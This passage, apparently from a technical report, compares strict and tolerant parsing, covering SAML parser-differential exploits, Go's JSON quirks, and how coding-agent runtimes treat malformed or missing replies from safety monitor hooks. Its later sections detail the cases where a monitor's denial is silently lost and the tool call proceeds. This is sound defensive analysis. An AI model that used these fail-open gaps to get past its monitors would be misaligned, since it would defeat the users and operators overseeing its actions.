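Strictness also shuts out anyone who can't or won't comply. Thomson and Schinazi accept excluding them deliberately, but recommend first finding out who would be affected, because a split in the protocol can do more harm than the errors. In the one case where they accept silence, a server that keeps no record of its connections may have to discard bad messages from unknown senders without replying, because attackers can exploit its error replies to flood someone else.

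### The best case for tolerance

Tolerating malformed input is easiest to defend when nobody can fix the sender. *Postel's Law again* (2017) makes this argument for digital preservation. An archive has to open files whose authors may be dead and whose software may no longer exist, so rejecting a malformed file does not get the archive a corrected one.

Old receivers can also make a protocol hard to change. APNIC's *Lessons learned from the robustness principle* (2019) points out that systems as old as Windows XP remain in use. If they ignore reserved bits, parts of a message set aside for later, designers can give those bits a meaning without breaking the old systems. Allman makes the same point with an imaginary field that must be zero until a later version of a protocol uses it. If every receiver rejected nonzero values, introducing that version would be nearly impossible. But if receivers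 don't check the field, some senders will leave random data in it or use it for their own purposes, and nobody will notice until the new version arrives.

Strict rules can also penalize the wrong party. Networks use BGP to tell each other which addresses they can reach, and a router may pass on information from distant networks without checking it, so the neighbor that delivers an invalid update may not have caused the error. The 2006 standard nevertheless required the receiver to reset the whole session with that neighbor. Thomson and Schinazi report that many operators ignored this requirement and treated only the affected route as withdrawn, and that a later standard adopted the practice with precise rules.

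The BGP case is probably the best evidence against "Fail Fast and Hard", because engineers who ran real networks found the prescribed failure too disruptive. Instead, they stopped using the affected route and kept the others, without guessing what the damaged update meant. In an agent runtime, the closest equivalent is to block only the call whose check failed and let the agent continue with other work.

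### Two ways to handle a broken web page

For years, browsers accepted faulty HTML, the language of web pages, and each repaired it in its own way. According to Allman, missing closing tags were so common that they became a de facto standard, which made complicated pages a "nightmare" to build.

In 2000, the World Wide Web Consortium standardized XHTML, a stricter version of HTML based on XML, a general format for structured documents. XML requires a parser to stop normal processing at the first fatal error, so one unclosed tag could leave a reader with an error message instead of the full page.

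Most authors never encountered this rule, because servers could label XHTML pages as ordinary HTML, which browsers parsed tolerantly. Internet Explorer, for years the most popular browser, did not accept the proper XHTML label until 2011. XHTML thus failed one of RFC 9413's conditions, since authors were unlikely to encounter a strict parser. Readers often saw the errors too, and could do nothing about them except use another browser.

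HTML5 still tolerates malformed input, but its standard defines the result for every possible input, so browsers don't have to guess. For example, the bold and italic sections overlap incorrectly in `<b>one <i>two</b> three</i>`. The standard requires the browser to end the italics where the bold ends and then restart them for the last word. A browser may stop at the error instead, but it may not repair it differently.

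RFC 9413 distinguishes protocols that define their error handling precisely, as HTML5 does, from protocols that depend on different developers making compatible guesses. This distinction matters more than the one between strict and tolerant parsing. One contributor to *deprecating Postel's principle- considered harmful* found specifications like HTML5's "abhorrent" to read, but conceded that the approach works for the web, which had to deal with "post-robustness-principle technical debt".

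Like HTML5, a runtime that blocks the call after every unreadable reply has a defined result for every input, but its rule fits in one sentence. HTML5 needed far longer rules because readers want to see a page even if it is broken. A badly repaired page usually just looks odd, so repair is less risky there than for a monitor's decision, where a mistake could let an agent delete someone's files.

### New fields and old software

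RFC 9413 distinguishes extensibility from tolerance. If a specification defines in advance how to handle unfamiliar fields, those fields are no longer unexpected, and a receiver that skips them as specified is following the protocol.

The simplest such rule is "must ignore", under which old software skips any field it doesn't recognize. It works when the new field only adds information, such as a longer explanation of a denial. It fails when the new field limits the meaning of an old one. Consider this invented reply:

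`{"decision": "allow", "sandbox": true}`

The monitor allows the call only in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. An older runtime that doesn't recognize the field containing this restriction ignores it and allows the call unconditionally. The message is valid JSON, so a syntax check would not catch the error.

A "must understand" rule prevents this by letting the sender mark certain fields as essential. X.509, the format of the certificates that identify secure websites, flags each extension as critical or non-critical. Internet standards allow software to skip an unfamiliar non-critical extension but require it to reject a certificate with an unfamiliar critical one. One critical extension limits which domain names a certificate authority may vouch for. Software that ignored it could accept certificates for domains outside that limit.

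JOSE, a family of standards for signing and encrypting JSON data, uses a header named `crit` to list the extensions that a recipient cannot safely ignore. If the recipient doesn't understand one of these extensions, it must reject the message, even if the JSON parses correctly. It ignores unknown headers that aren't on the list.

Neither mechanism works retroactively. A program that doesn't support `crit` may ignore it as an unknown header, along with the extension it marks as critical. Designers therefore need to include the mechanism in the first version or make sure that old software rejects the new version entirely. Marking too much as critical also causes software to reject messages it could have handled adequately.

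Both rules concern unfamiliar fields, so they do not directly settle how a runtime should handle an unfamiliar value in a familiar field, such as "refuse" in the decision field. A runtime can ignore an unfamiliar explanation field and still have a decision to act on, but not if it ignores the value of the decision field.

### When one organization controls both ends

Much of the case for tolerating malformed messages assumes that the sender and receiver belong to unrelated parties. A company that writes both its monitor and its runtime can change them on the same day. If a strict parser rejects a message because of a stray greeting, someone can edit the script, and the company doesn't have to accommodate abandoned software or networks run by others. RFC 9413's conditions for deliberate intolerance are much easier to meet in this setting than on the Internet.

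The security argument for strict parsing is also stronger for agents and their monitors than for Internet protocols in general. Thomson and Schinazi warn that the harms of tolerance are "especially acute" when security depends on both sides agreeing about what a message means, as it does when a monitor allows or denies an action. A runtime that misreads a single denial can do damage within hours, while protocol decay takes years.

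Still, many users write hooks for a runtime that another company maintains, and they can't change its parser. They also copy scripts from one another. If a popular runtime accepts a common formatting mistake, scripts containing it will keep working and spreading, and competing products will have to accept the mistake too in order to run them. This would be protocol decay on a smaller scale, but it is a prediction based on what happened to Internet protocols, because agent hooks are too new to have much documented history.

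A company that controls both the agents and the monitor can still have version differences between them. It may update its monitoring service on Monday while some laptops keep last month's runtime until Friday. During that week, the old software receives new decisions and fields, as happens on the Internet, so the format still needs rules for handling them.

The argument that rejecting malformed messages gets bugs fixed applies least well when the monitor is a language model. Rose and Thomson rely on a programmer who sees the error and fixes the bug permanently. A model may produce a malformed reply once in many calls, with no single line of code to correct. Its operators can change the prompt, restrict its output format or ask again, but rejecting a bad reply does not by itself make the next one better.

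## Security failures caused by two parsers reading one message differently

A parser differential occurs when two programs interpret the same message differently. Most cause confusion at worst. A differential becomes a security failure when one program checks a message and another acts on it, because an attacker can then write a message that passes the check under the first program's interpretation and does damage under the second's.

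*Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers*, a June 2025 article by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, describes a typical arrangement in which a web service receives a request and checks with an authorization service whether the user may make it. The authorization service parses the request as an ordinary user's action and approves it. The web service then parses the same text as an administrator's action and carries it out. Trail of Bits has seen this design several times in its audits and has bypassed the check in some of them.

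An agent runtime and its monitor can also interpret the same message differently, whichever one sends it. The monitor may evaluate one command while the runtime runs another, or the runtime may read the monitor's denial as an approval.

When two programs read a malformed message differently, strict parsing by either one prevents the failure, provided that rejecting the message also stops the action. Strict parsing doesn't help if the message is valid, so the programs have to interpret it the same way, or the second has to act on what the first extracted instead of parsing the message again.

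### How an ordinary user could sign in as anyone

The best-documented recent case concerns SAML, the Security Assertion Markup Language, which lets people use one company account to sign in to many applications. An identity provider, often run by the employer, checks who the user is and writes an XML message for the application. The message may convey little more than a username. The provider signs it because it travels through the user's browser, where the user could alter it.

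The same content can be written in many ways in XML, so before signing, the provider converts the user's data to a standard form (canonicalization). It then computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the result, puts the hash in its own block, and signs that block. The application has to check that the hash matches the user's data and that the signature matches the block.

Many Ruby applications leave this work to ruby-saml, an open-source library with more than 122 million downloads, according to RubyGems' *ruby-saml 1.18.1* (2025). The library used two XML parsers during the check: REXML, which is written in pure Ruby, and Nokogiri, which wraps several older parsing libraries. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* suggests that the developers added Nokogiri because REXML did not support canonicalization.

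REXML supplied the signature and the expected hash, while Nokogiri supplied the signed block and the user's data. Researchers constructed messages in which each parser found a different signature element. The library then compared a genuine signed block with its signature, and a forged username with a hash that the attacker had computed. Both comparisons succeeded, even though the attacker's hash was not part of the signed block.

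An attacker with one valid signature made with the organization's key could sign in as any user. Anyone with an ordinary account at the organization could get such a signature, and in some cases the identity provider published a signed file that also worked. GitHub found that GitLab, another code-hosting platform, was vulnerable to this attack.

GitHub had stopped using ruby-saml in 2014 and was considering using it again, so it invited selected researchers to attack its test systems. One of them, who goes by ahacker1, reported a bypass on November 4, 2024. Eight days later, GitHub's Peter Stöckli found another that defeated the countermeasures planned for the first. GitHub Security Lab lists the two as CVE-2025-25291 and CVE-2025-25292 and says their causes are basically identical. *SAML roulette* reports that the web security company PortSwigger had been working on the same flaws independently.

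Strict parsing would have helped only a little. By default, Nokogiri records syntax errors in a list and keeps parsing, so the calling program has to check the list. According to GitHub, checking it would have blocked at least one of the attacks without removing the differential. Even with two parsers, it would have been better to take the expected hash from the block whose signature the library verified. The library had already extracted that block, and using its hash would have made the forged username fail the comparison.

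### A fix that held on one branch and failed on another

Ruby-saml's maintainer, Sixto Martín, released version 1.18.0 on March 12, 2025, four months after the first report. The release kept both parsers because removing one would have broken programs that relied on the library's existing behavior. Version 1.18.1 still depends on both, according to RubyGems.

On the same day, Martín released version 1.12.4 for people on an older branch, and OSV's *GHSA-754f-8gm6-c4r2* (2025) lists it as the fix for all versions before 1.13.0. PortSwigger's *The Fragile Lock*, which Zakhar Fedotkin presented at the Black Hat Europe conference in December 2025, tests that fix. Version 1.12.4 added two checks, one to reject messages containing a document type declaration, an old XML feature that one of the attacks had used, and one to reject messages that were not well-formed XML.

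These strict-parsing measures stopped PortSwigger's original attack. But Fedotkin then found well-formed messages that REXML and Nokogiri still read differently. The messages also passed the library's schema validation, because SAML's schema lets senders put arbitrary extensions in certain places. Of these cases, this is probably the clearest evidence that two parsers can read a message differently even after it passes both a syntax check and schema validation.

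Fedotkin also used a simpler flaw. When canonicalization failed, Nokogiri returned an empty string rather than an error. Ruby-saml hashed the empty string and continued "as if canonicalization succeeded", according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-66568* (2025). The library treated a failure as a result, so the flaw did not require two parsers to read the message differently. A runtime can similarly treat a faulty hook's lack of output as an abstention.

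In December 2025, NVD's *CVE-2025-66567 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attributed the remaining differential to an incomplete fix for CVE-2025-25292. The entry lists all versions up to and including 1.12.4 as affected, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-66567* (2025) states that version 1.18.0 is not. Anyone who installed 1.12.4 in March and did not upgrade again therefore stayed exposed for nine months, although a safe version was available the whole time.

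Fedotkin concludes that incremental fixes are insufficient and that SAML libraries need restructuring. The history of ruby-saml partly supports him. Its release notes, as reproduced by ecosyste.ms, include fixes for signature flaws in 2016, mishandled XML comments in 2018 and another sign-in bypass in 2024. But version 1.18.0 resists the attacks that defeated 1.12.4, even though it contains the same two parsers. This fits GitHub's view that the broken link between hash and signature mattered more than the number of parsers. Fedotkin also found the canonicalization flaw in PHP libraries, but not in the XMLSec Library or Shibboleth's xmlsectool.

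### Verifying one text and reading another

Node-SAML, a library for JavaScript applications, had a similar problem in CVE-2025-54419. *CVE-2025-54419* (Trojanowska-Korepta, 2026) traces it to two bugs that were harmless separately. The signature checker treated the contents of one obscure kind of XML node as ordinary text, while the code that read the username discarded those nodes. A user could remove characters from their username without invalidating the signature and sign in under the name that remained.

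The signature check returned only true or false, which indicated "whether something was validly signed, but not what", as Trojanowska-Korepta writes. The reading component therefore went back to the original message. Version 5.1.0 fixed this by reading the user's data only from the content that the check had verified, so it no longer matters that the checking component still departs from the XML standard.

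A stricter checker would also have stopped this attack, because correct canonicalization would have produced a different hash. But it would have fixed only one difference between the two parsers. The actual fix removed the second reading, along with any undiscovered differences.

Like that true or false, a monitor's "allow" doesn't normally repeat the command it approves, so it protects the user only if the runtime runs the same tool call it sent for checking. A runtime that parsed the model's output again before running the call would repeat Node-SAML's mistake.

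### An error code that counted as approval

Intruder's *CVE-2026-15981* (2026) describes a flaw in miniOrange's SAML plugin for WordPress that, by contrast, involved no disagreement between parsers. The plugin checked signatures with a standard PHP function that returns 1 for a valid signature, 0 for an invalid one and −1 if an error prevents the check. The plugin only tested whether the result counted as true, and PHP counts every number except zero as true. A signature that caused an error therefore passed, and an attacker with no account could sign in as an administrator. The Hacker News' *Attackers Target miniOrange SAML Flaws That Can Grant WordPress Admin Access* (2026) reported in August that attackers were scanning for the flaw.

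This SAML case is the closest to a hook's reply, because there are only a few possible answers and one of them means that the check failed. Strict parsing at one end would have fixed the flaw completely, since the plugin only needed to accept the number 1 and reject everything else.

### The same message in JSON

Trail of Bits' *SAML* (2026) attributes SAML's continuing problems largely to the complexity of XML and recommends moving to OpenID Connect, a newer sign-in standard based on JSON. Most hook replies already use JSON, which is much simpler than XML, but two programs can still read the same JSON message differently.

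The June 2025 Trail of Bits article examines the parsers in the standard library of Go, a programming language common in web services. The newer JSON package in the table was a proposal at the time.

| Irregularity in the message | Go's original JSON package | Go's newer JSON package | Go's XML package |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same field twice | Accepts it and uses the last | Rejects the message | Accepts it and uses the last |
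| A field name with the wrong capitals | Treats it as a match | Does not match it | Does not match it |
| An unknown field | Ignores it, with an option to reject | Ignores it, with an option to reject | Ignores it |
| Stray text before the message | Rejects the message | Rejects the message | Ignores the text |
| Stray text after the message | Rejects the message, except when reading from a stream | Rejects the message | Ignores the text |

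Suppose a monitor's reply contains two decision fields, first a deny and then an allow. Go's original JSON package returns the allow, as most JSON parsers would. But seven of the 49 parsers in a comparison by the security firm Bishop Fox, cited by Trail of Bits, used the first value and would return the deny. Bray's JSON standard permits both results because it only recommends that names within an object be unique.

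A schema usually can't catch the duplicate, because most validators examine the object the parser has built, which contains only one of the two decisions. The parser itself has to reject the message, which means being stricter than the JSON standard requires. Either end can do this, as long as the rejection blocks the call.

Trail of Bits considers ignoring capitalization in field names the most serious of Go's parsing quirks. The original package accepts "Decision" or "DECISION" where the program specifies "decision". If a message contains several spellings, the package uses the last one, even if an earlier one matches exactly. Go's documentation says the package prefers exact matches. The default parsers for JavaScript, Python, Rust, Ruby and Java don't behave this way, so a Go program and a program in almost any other language can read the same message differently. Developers could not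 switch the behavior off. Trail of Bits wrote a stricter wrapper as a stopgap, but it parses every message twice and still doesn't detect two fields with identical spelling.

Stray text at the end causes trouble only with Go's streaming interface, which reads the first JSON object and leaves the rest. Web servers often use this interface to read requests. If a reply contained two objects with opposite decisions, a program using the interface would obey the first, while a program that strictly parsed the whole reply would reject it.

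### A sound check and a tolerant reader

Trail of Bits also cites an older flaw in Vault, a HashiCorp product that stores passwords and keys for other software. A program running on Amazon's cloud can prove its identity by sending Vault a signed request meant for Amazon's identity service. Vault forwards the request, and Amazon replies with an XML document that identifies the program.

Researchers at Google's Project Zero found that an attacker controlled enough of the request to make Amazon reply in JSON instead of XML. Vault still passed the reply to Go's XML parser, which skipped everything that did not resemble XML and extracted an identity from text that the attacker had partly supplied. The flaw, CVE-2020-16250, let the attacker bypass authentication.

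Amazon's service correctly checked the request and sent a well-formed reply. The failure was in Vault's tolerant parser, which searched the reply for something it could use. A runtime that searches a monitor's reply for a decision takes the same risk. Strict parsing by Vault would have stopped the attack, because a JSON document is not valid XML. It was also the practical remedy, because the two companies could hardly have shared one parser.

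### Stricter defaults and their slow spread

Go's newer package, `encoding/json/v2`, was an experimental feature in Go 1.25, according to the Go Blog. It became a regular package in Go 1.27, which Go (2026) announced on August 19, 2026. It rejects duplicate names and text that isn't valid UTF-8, the standard text encoding. The original package silently substitutes a replacement character for invalid UTF-8. The new package still accepts unknown fields unless the developer chooses to reject them.

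The original package keeps its old, lenient behavior because existing programs may depend on it, even though Go (2026) has rebuilt the package on the new code. Compatibility was also the reason for ruby-saml's two parsers. Go's *encoding/json/v2 Migration Guide* says that the original package "will never go away" and that developers don't have to switch. The stricter defaults therefore protect only programs whose developers choose them.

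For developers who do switch, the guide describes a tool that runs both packages on live data and reports every difference while still returning the old result. This is a practical way to look for parser differentials, but it finds only those that ordinary traffic triggers, so it may miss the ones an attacker would use.

Switching only some programs to a package that rejects duplicate names can create a new disagreement, because the other programs will still accept those messages. For example, if a reply had two decision fields that both held a deny, the old package would read a deny and the new one would report an error. A runtime that used the new package and failed open would then lose the denial.

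### Root causes in older cases

*A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* (Ali and Smith, LangSec workshop, 2023) analyzes 18 examples and groups them by root cause. It doesn't address whether strict parsing at one end would have been enough, but its descriptions suggest an answer for each group.

| Root cause | Examples | One of them | Would strict parsing at one end have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
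| Programming bug | 3 | Android's signature verifier read a large length as a negative number | Yes, because no length is negative |
| Disagreement about where a field ends | 3 | Internet Explorer cut an address short when displaying it but not when fetching the page | Yes, by rejecting the character that caused the cut |
| Error in an underlying format | 1 | Zoom's server and app divided the same invalid text into characters differently | Yes, by rejecting the invalid text |
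| Different standard forms | 1 | Two servers in an F5 network product simplified the same web address differently | No, because the address was valid |
| Meaning that one program ignores | 1 | GitLab's front server ignored a header that changed the type of request for the server behind it | No, because the request was valid |
| Duplicate names | 4 | Android verified one of two files with the same name and installed the other | Yes, but only with a rule stricter than the format's own |
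| Human misreading | 4 | A file's name looked like part of a PDF reader's security prompt | No, because the mistake was a person's |
| Ambiguous specification | 1 | Email programs disagree about underscores in host names | No, because the rules themselves were unclear |

The numbers don't measure how common each cause is, because Ali and Smith limited the number of examples per cause and chose only cases whose cause they could establish from public information. Some examples also have more than one cause. Still, the four cases of duplicate names show that the problem occurs in very different formats, including ZIP archives, JSON, web addresses and email headers.

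In their survey, Ali and Smith also find that the message is often invalid and both parsers should have rejected it, whereas theory usually assumes that both accept a valid message and build different structures from it. This finding supports strict parsing. The GitLab case, however, involved no syntactic disagreement, so even comparing the structures that the two parsers build would have missed it. Such comparisons are also difficult with real programs. A procedure exists for deciding whether two context-free grammars assign the same structures, but Ali and Smith report that shotgun parsing is common, and in one case they found a text-search tool used in place of a parser.

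A simple hook reply avoids several of these causes. It needs no canonical form, and a short list of permitted decisions leaves little room for ambiguity. Any JSON message can still contain duplicate names or invalid text, but strict parsing can reject both.

### What the cases leave unknown

Case reports can't show how often parser differentials occur, because nobody knows how many systems use two parsers without harm. GitHub, which stresses that a differential is not automatically exploitable, had to notice the two parsers, work out whether a disagreement between them would matter, find a disagreement, and then build a working attack. Researchers rarely publish searches that fail at one of these steps.

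The number of reports also depends on who is looking for flaws. One researcher, ahacker1, found the ruby-saml bypass of 2024, one of the two from 2025 and the Node-SAML flaw. A run of SAML vulnerabilities may therefore be due as much to a few skilled people focusing on valuable targets as to the quality of SAML software. The damage is also hard to estimate, because GitHub knew of no reliable way for ruby-saml users to tell that they had been attacked.

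None of these cases involves an AI agent and its monitor. This is only weak evidence that agents don't have the problem, because Ali and Smith wrote before hooks for coding agents were common, and the other researchers studied sign-in systems and web services. User reports about agent products, such as one about malformed replies in Cursor, describe what a runtime does with a reply it can't read, rather than two parsers reading the same reply differently.

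A hook's reply is also less exposed to tampering than the messages in the SAML cases. A SAML message passes through the attacker's browser, where the attacker can rewrite any part of it. A hook's reply usually goes straight from the monitor to the runtime, so an outsider can influence it only through text that the monitor reads or quotes. The tool call is more exposed than the reply because an outsider's text can shape the command itself. Strict parsing of the JSON around the command does not help the monitor and Bash interpret the command the same way.

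## What agent products do when a hook's reply is missing or unreadable

Most coding agents let a tool call proceed if the hook that should have checked it fails. Anthropic and Cursor offer a setting that blocks the call instead. GitHub Copilot denies the call by default if the hook crashes, but not if the hook times out. OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent, Codex, doesn't specify much of this behavior.

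### Four products compared

The table covers hooks that run before a tool call, under each product's default settings. Anthropic, Cursor, GitHub and OpenAI don't date their hook documentation, so the last row gives a date in 2026 when each page had this content.

| Failure | Claude Code | Cursor | GitHub Copilot | OpenAI Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hook cannot start | Not blocked | Not blocked, if the shell returns an error code | Blocked | Not stated |
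| The hook crashes | Not blocked | Not blocked | Blocked | Not stated |
| The hook times out | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not stated |
| HTTP error | Not blocked | No HTTP hooks | Not blocked | No HTTP hooks |
| Output does not parse | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not stated |
| Output breaks the schema | Not blocked | Not stated | Not stated | Not blocked for some unsupported fields, otherwise not stated |
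| Setting that blocks on failure | `onFailure` | `failClosed` | None listed | None listed |
| Documentation as of | November 22 | September 4 | August 26 | May 26 |

Cursor's documentation doesn't mention hooks that cannot start. A shell normally returns exit code 126 or 127 for them, and Cursor lets the action proceed after any code except 0 and 2, so such a hook probably wouldn't block the action. What happens to a call that isn't blocked also differs slightly between products. In Claude Code and Copilot, the ordinary permission rules still apply to the call, while Cursor and OpenAI say only that the action proceeds or that the call continues.

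Some smaller products handle hook failures much as Claude Code does. According to OpenHands, an open-source agent platform, its development kit matches Claude Code's hook contract, so exit code 2 blocks the operation and any other non-zero code is a non-blocking error. Command Code, another coding agent, logs a warning and still runs the tool when a hook's output doesn't parse or breaks the schema, according to its *Hooks Reference*.

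The variety of uses for hooks helps explain why some fail open. Cursor suggests them for running formatters and collecting analytics as well as for gating risky operations. Work may need to stop when a gate breaks, but not when a formatter does. The runtime has no way to distinguish the two unless someone labels them, which is the purpose of `onFailure` and `failClosed`. GitHub relies on the type of event instead. Command hooks that run before a tool call fail closed when they crash, while for most other events Copilot logs the error and continues.

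### Exit codes and printed decisions

Exit code 2 denies a tool call in all four products. In Copilot, every other non-zero code denies it too. In Claude Code and Cursor, those codes mean the hook itself has failed.

The special exit code probably exists because many programs return 1 when they crash. If 1 also meant "deny", the runtime couldn't distinguish a denial from a crash. A product that fails open needs this distinction because it must block the call after a denial but allow it after a crash. Copilot doesn't need it because it blocks the call in both cases.

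The distinction isn't exact, because exit code 2 has other meanings too. Python, for example, exits with code 2 when it can't find the script it was told to run, so by Claude Code's rules, a hook that starts a missing Python script should block every call it matches. In Anthropic's example, a hook starts a missing script with Node, a program that runs JavaScript, and the call goes ahead. For a few events, such as the agent finishing its work, Claude Code doesn't treat exit code 2 as a block if the hook prints no output and reports a missing file. This exception doesn't cover hooks that run before a tool call.

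Claude Code also considers what the script printed. The two channels combine as follows, unless the user has told the runtime to block on failure:

| Printed output | Exit code 0 | Exit code 2 | Any other exit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON that fits the schema | The decision applies | Blocked | The decision applies |
| JSON that does not parse or breaks the schema | Not blocked, with an error notice | Blocked | Not blocked, with an error notice |
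| Plain text or nothing | Abstention | Blocked | Not blocked, with an error notice |

As the top right entry shows, if a script prints a valid decision and then exits with code 1, Claude Code ignores the exit code and follows the decision. A deny still takes effect after a crash, which is probably what the script's author wanted, but so does an allow. Suppose a script runs two checks, prints an allow before both have finished, and crashes during the second. Claude Code then skips the permission prompt as if both checks had passed. Copilot denies the call in the same situation.

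### What `onFailure` covers

Since version 2.1.295, users of Claude Code have been able to add `"onFailure": "block"` to a hook. Anthropic gives the motive plainly: without it, a policy hook with a wrong path or a crashing script "lets everything through". With the setting in place, the runtime blocks the call in these cases:

- The hook cannot start.
- A script exits with a code other than 0 or 2, even if it printed an allow.
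- A web service can't be reached or returns an HTTP status outside the 200s.
- The hook reaches its time limit.
- The output is JSON that doesn't parse or breaks the schema.

This looks like a complete list of failures, but it leaves out plain text from a script. Claude Code treats a script's output as JSON only if it begins with `{` and ends with `}`. It regards almost everything else as plain text, which isn't a failure. This is why a greeting before a deny makes the deny disappear, and the same rule applies to some replies that break off early. Consider an invented reply, shortened for clarity:

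`{"hookSpecificOutput": {"permissionDecision": "deny"}}`

If the final bracket is missing, the output still ends with a bracket, so Claude Code reports a parse failure and `onFailure` blocks the call. If both closing brackets are missing, Claude Code treats the output as plain text and, if the exit code is 0, as an abstention. The call then falls through, so the more damaged reply is handled more leniently. A script that fails while printing will often also return an error code, which `onFailure` catches. The gap matters most for scripts that exit normally after printing only part of a decision.

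An empty body from a web service still counts as an abstention, but if `onFailure` is set, any other successful response that isn't a JSON object blocks the call. A monitor is therefore better protected against a truncated reply when it runs as a web service than when it runs as a script.

Claude Code also treats the whole output as a parse failure if a script prints two JSON objects on separate lines and at least one sets a recognized field. This avoids the risk that a tolerant parser would pick the wrong object, but under the default setting Claude Code discards both decisions and doesn't block the call.

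The `onFailure` setting works only for hooks that use scripts or web services. Claude Code can also call a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside software, and use its answer as a decision. If the MCP server isn't connected or the tool reports an error, the agent's call goes ahead. Anthropic doesn't offer `onFailure` for these hooks or for hooks that consult a language model. The setting also has no effect on hooks that run in the background or when the agent finishes. Blocking when the agent finishes would send the model back to work, but the model can't repair a hook that won't run.

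`onFailure` also requires a minimum version, which Anthropic specifies, but a team may share one settings file among laptops with different versions. If an older version ignores the unfamiliar field, the hook silently fails open on that laptop. "Must understand" rules in Internet protocols address this problem, because the new field restricts what an old one permits.

### When Claude Code blocks without the setting

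Some hook failures block a tool call in Claude Code even if nobody has set `onFailure`. This can happen on Windows, where Claude Code normally runs hook commands in Git Bash, a version of Bash that comes with Git for Windows. If it can't find Git Bash, it uses PowerShell, Microsoft's own shell, where a script written for Bash may fail. Anthropic says that a hook that fails or times out in this situation can block the tool call, because only exit codes 0 and 2 count as a verdict.

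A PowerShell hook that blocks on failure stops doing so once someone installs Git for Windows and Claude Code finds Git Bash. The person installing it may not know that it changes how a safety check fails. Anthropic recommends setting `onFailure` explicitly so that the result is the same with or without Git Bash.

If a hook script prints an allow and then leaves a background process running with the hook's output still open, Claude Code blocks the call with a "suspect capture" error because the output may not have been captured properly. But if the background process makes the decision and prints a deny after Claude Code has stopped reading, the deny has no effect. Anthropic therefore tells people to print the decision before starting a background process.

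The largest exception concerns the Agent SDK, a kit for building applications on top of Claude Code. It lets a developer register a callback, a function in the application's own code, as a hook. According to Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks*, as it stood on October 24, 2026, Claude Code doesn't run the tool call if a `PreToolUse` callback times out. By default, it does let the call proceed if a script times out at the same point.

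Anthropic explains this choice most clearly for two other events. Callbacks that check a user's prompt can act as policy gates, so if one times out, Claude Code never lets the prompt through "unscreened". If a callback that checks a change of model times out, Claude Code blocks the change because "A hook that doesn't answer hasn't approved the switch." This is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of denying access unless it has been permitted. The same reasoning applies equally well to a shell script that doesn't reply, so the difference in defaults between callbacks and shell scripts probably reflects who writes them and what they use them for.

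The SDK's history also shows that blocking the call is only part of handling a failure. Before version 2.1.210, when a hook didn't respond in time, Claude Code sent the model a message that the user had rejected the call. Sessions without a user then stopped and waited for input. The model now receives a message that the hook timed out, and it can continue with other work. Similarly, network operators learned to drop one damaged route without resetting the whole session.

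### Cursor's `failClosed` option

Cursor's exit codes work much as they do in Claude Code, and Cursor says it chose code 2 for compatibility. Each hook also has a `failClosed` option, off by default, that blocks the action if the hook crashes, times out or returns invalid JSON. Cursor recommends the option for security-critical hooks, particularly those that check MCP tool calls.

The description doesn't define "invalid JSON". The term clearly covers a reply with a missing bracket, but it may or may not cover an empty reply, plain text, or valid JSON without a decision. In *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user reports that version 3.4.17 began blocking when a hook returned `null`, which earlier versions had treated as permission. `null` is valid JSON, so the documented rule doesn't settle which behavior is correct.

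Cursor also recommends caution about the requests a hook reads. A hook can identify an MCP server by a name in the request. If the hook allows anything it doesn't recognize, Cursor advises the hook's author to deny the call when that name is missing or unexpected. Neither `failClosed` nor strict parsing by the runtime can correct errors in the hook's own parser.

Cursor can load hooks written for Claude Code, and the command-line version of Copilot reads Claude Code's settings files in a repository. One hook may therefore serve three products that treat its failures differently, so testing it in one doesn't show how it will fail in the others. If the script crashes, Claude Code and Cursor let the call proceed by default, while Copilot denies it. The `onFailure` option may not carry over either, because neither Cursor's nor GitHub's hook documentation lists it.

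### Copilot's mixed defaults

Copilot denies a tool call if the hook script that runs before it crashes or returns any non-zero exit code. The denial includes a message that the hook had an error, so the developer has something to investigate. Claude Code and Cursor normally deny the call after a hook failure only if the user has turned on `onFailure` or `failClosed`.

Copilot handles timeouts differently. It stops a script after 30 seconds by default, compared with 600 seconds in Claude Code and Codex, then shows a warning and passes the call to the ordinary permission rules. It does this even for policy hooks, which administrators install for a whole machine and ordinary users can't disable. GitHub's reason is that "a slow or unreachable hook must not silently block tool calls or work".

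That reason is only partly convincing. Copilot could block the call and say why, as it does after a crash, so the block wouldn't be silent. Lost work is a better reason. If a policy hook depends on a stalled server, every call it checks would take 30 seconds and end in a denial, and the developer couldn't switch the hook off. But a policy script that crashes on every call causes the same problem, and Copilot does block those calls.

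When a hook script consults a remote service that is down, how long the script waits can determine whether Copilot allows the call. If the script gives up after, say, ten seconds and exits with an error, Copilot denies the call. If the script is still waiting when Copilot's own time limit expires, Copilot allows it.

Hooks that use HTTP directly fail open after a network error, a timeout or a status outside the 200s. GitHub requires an encrypted connection for these hooks because the response can grant permission. Encryption makes it hard for an outsider to forge an allow response, but a lost connection still removes the check. GitHub describes both types of hook and tells users to choose the one that suits their security requirements.

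The choice matters most in Copilot's cloud agent, which runs in a temporary Linux environment on a remote machine. It has all tool permissions in advance and no user to ask, so a tool call normally runs if the hook returns no usable decision. Its firewall also blocks most outside servers by default, so an HTTP hook on a company's own server wouldn't stop any tool calls until an administrator allowed the connection.

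Copilot treats output it can't parse as no output. A script that reports its progress can have its decision ignored this way. Copilot removes progress messages if each is a complete JSON object on one line, then parses the rest as a single JSON document. If a progress message spans several lines, Copilot doesn't remove it, and the decision will probably be unreadable. If a script outputs two decisions in a row, Copilot ignores both, even if both are denials, because together they aren't a single JSON document.

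A script that crashes without returning a decision blocks the call, but one that prints a slightly malformed denial and exits normally does not. This is hard to justify on safety grounds, because the malformed denial is the stronger sign that something is wrong with the call.

### What is known about Codex

According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, exit code 0 with no output counts as success, exit code 2 denies the call, and Codex ignores plain text from a hook that runs before a tool call. If such a hook returns a field that Codex can read but doesn't support, Codex marks the run as failed, reports the error and continues the call. The page gives no general rule for crashes, timeouts or JSON that doesn't parse.

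OpenAI's May 11 version of the page also didn't mention those failures, and it said that unsupported fields "fail open". The May 26 version replaced that phrase with the description of the failed run and the error report. The tool call still goes ahead, but the newer text at least commits OpenAI to reporting the problem.

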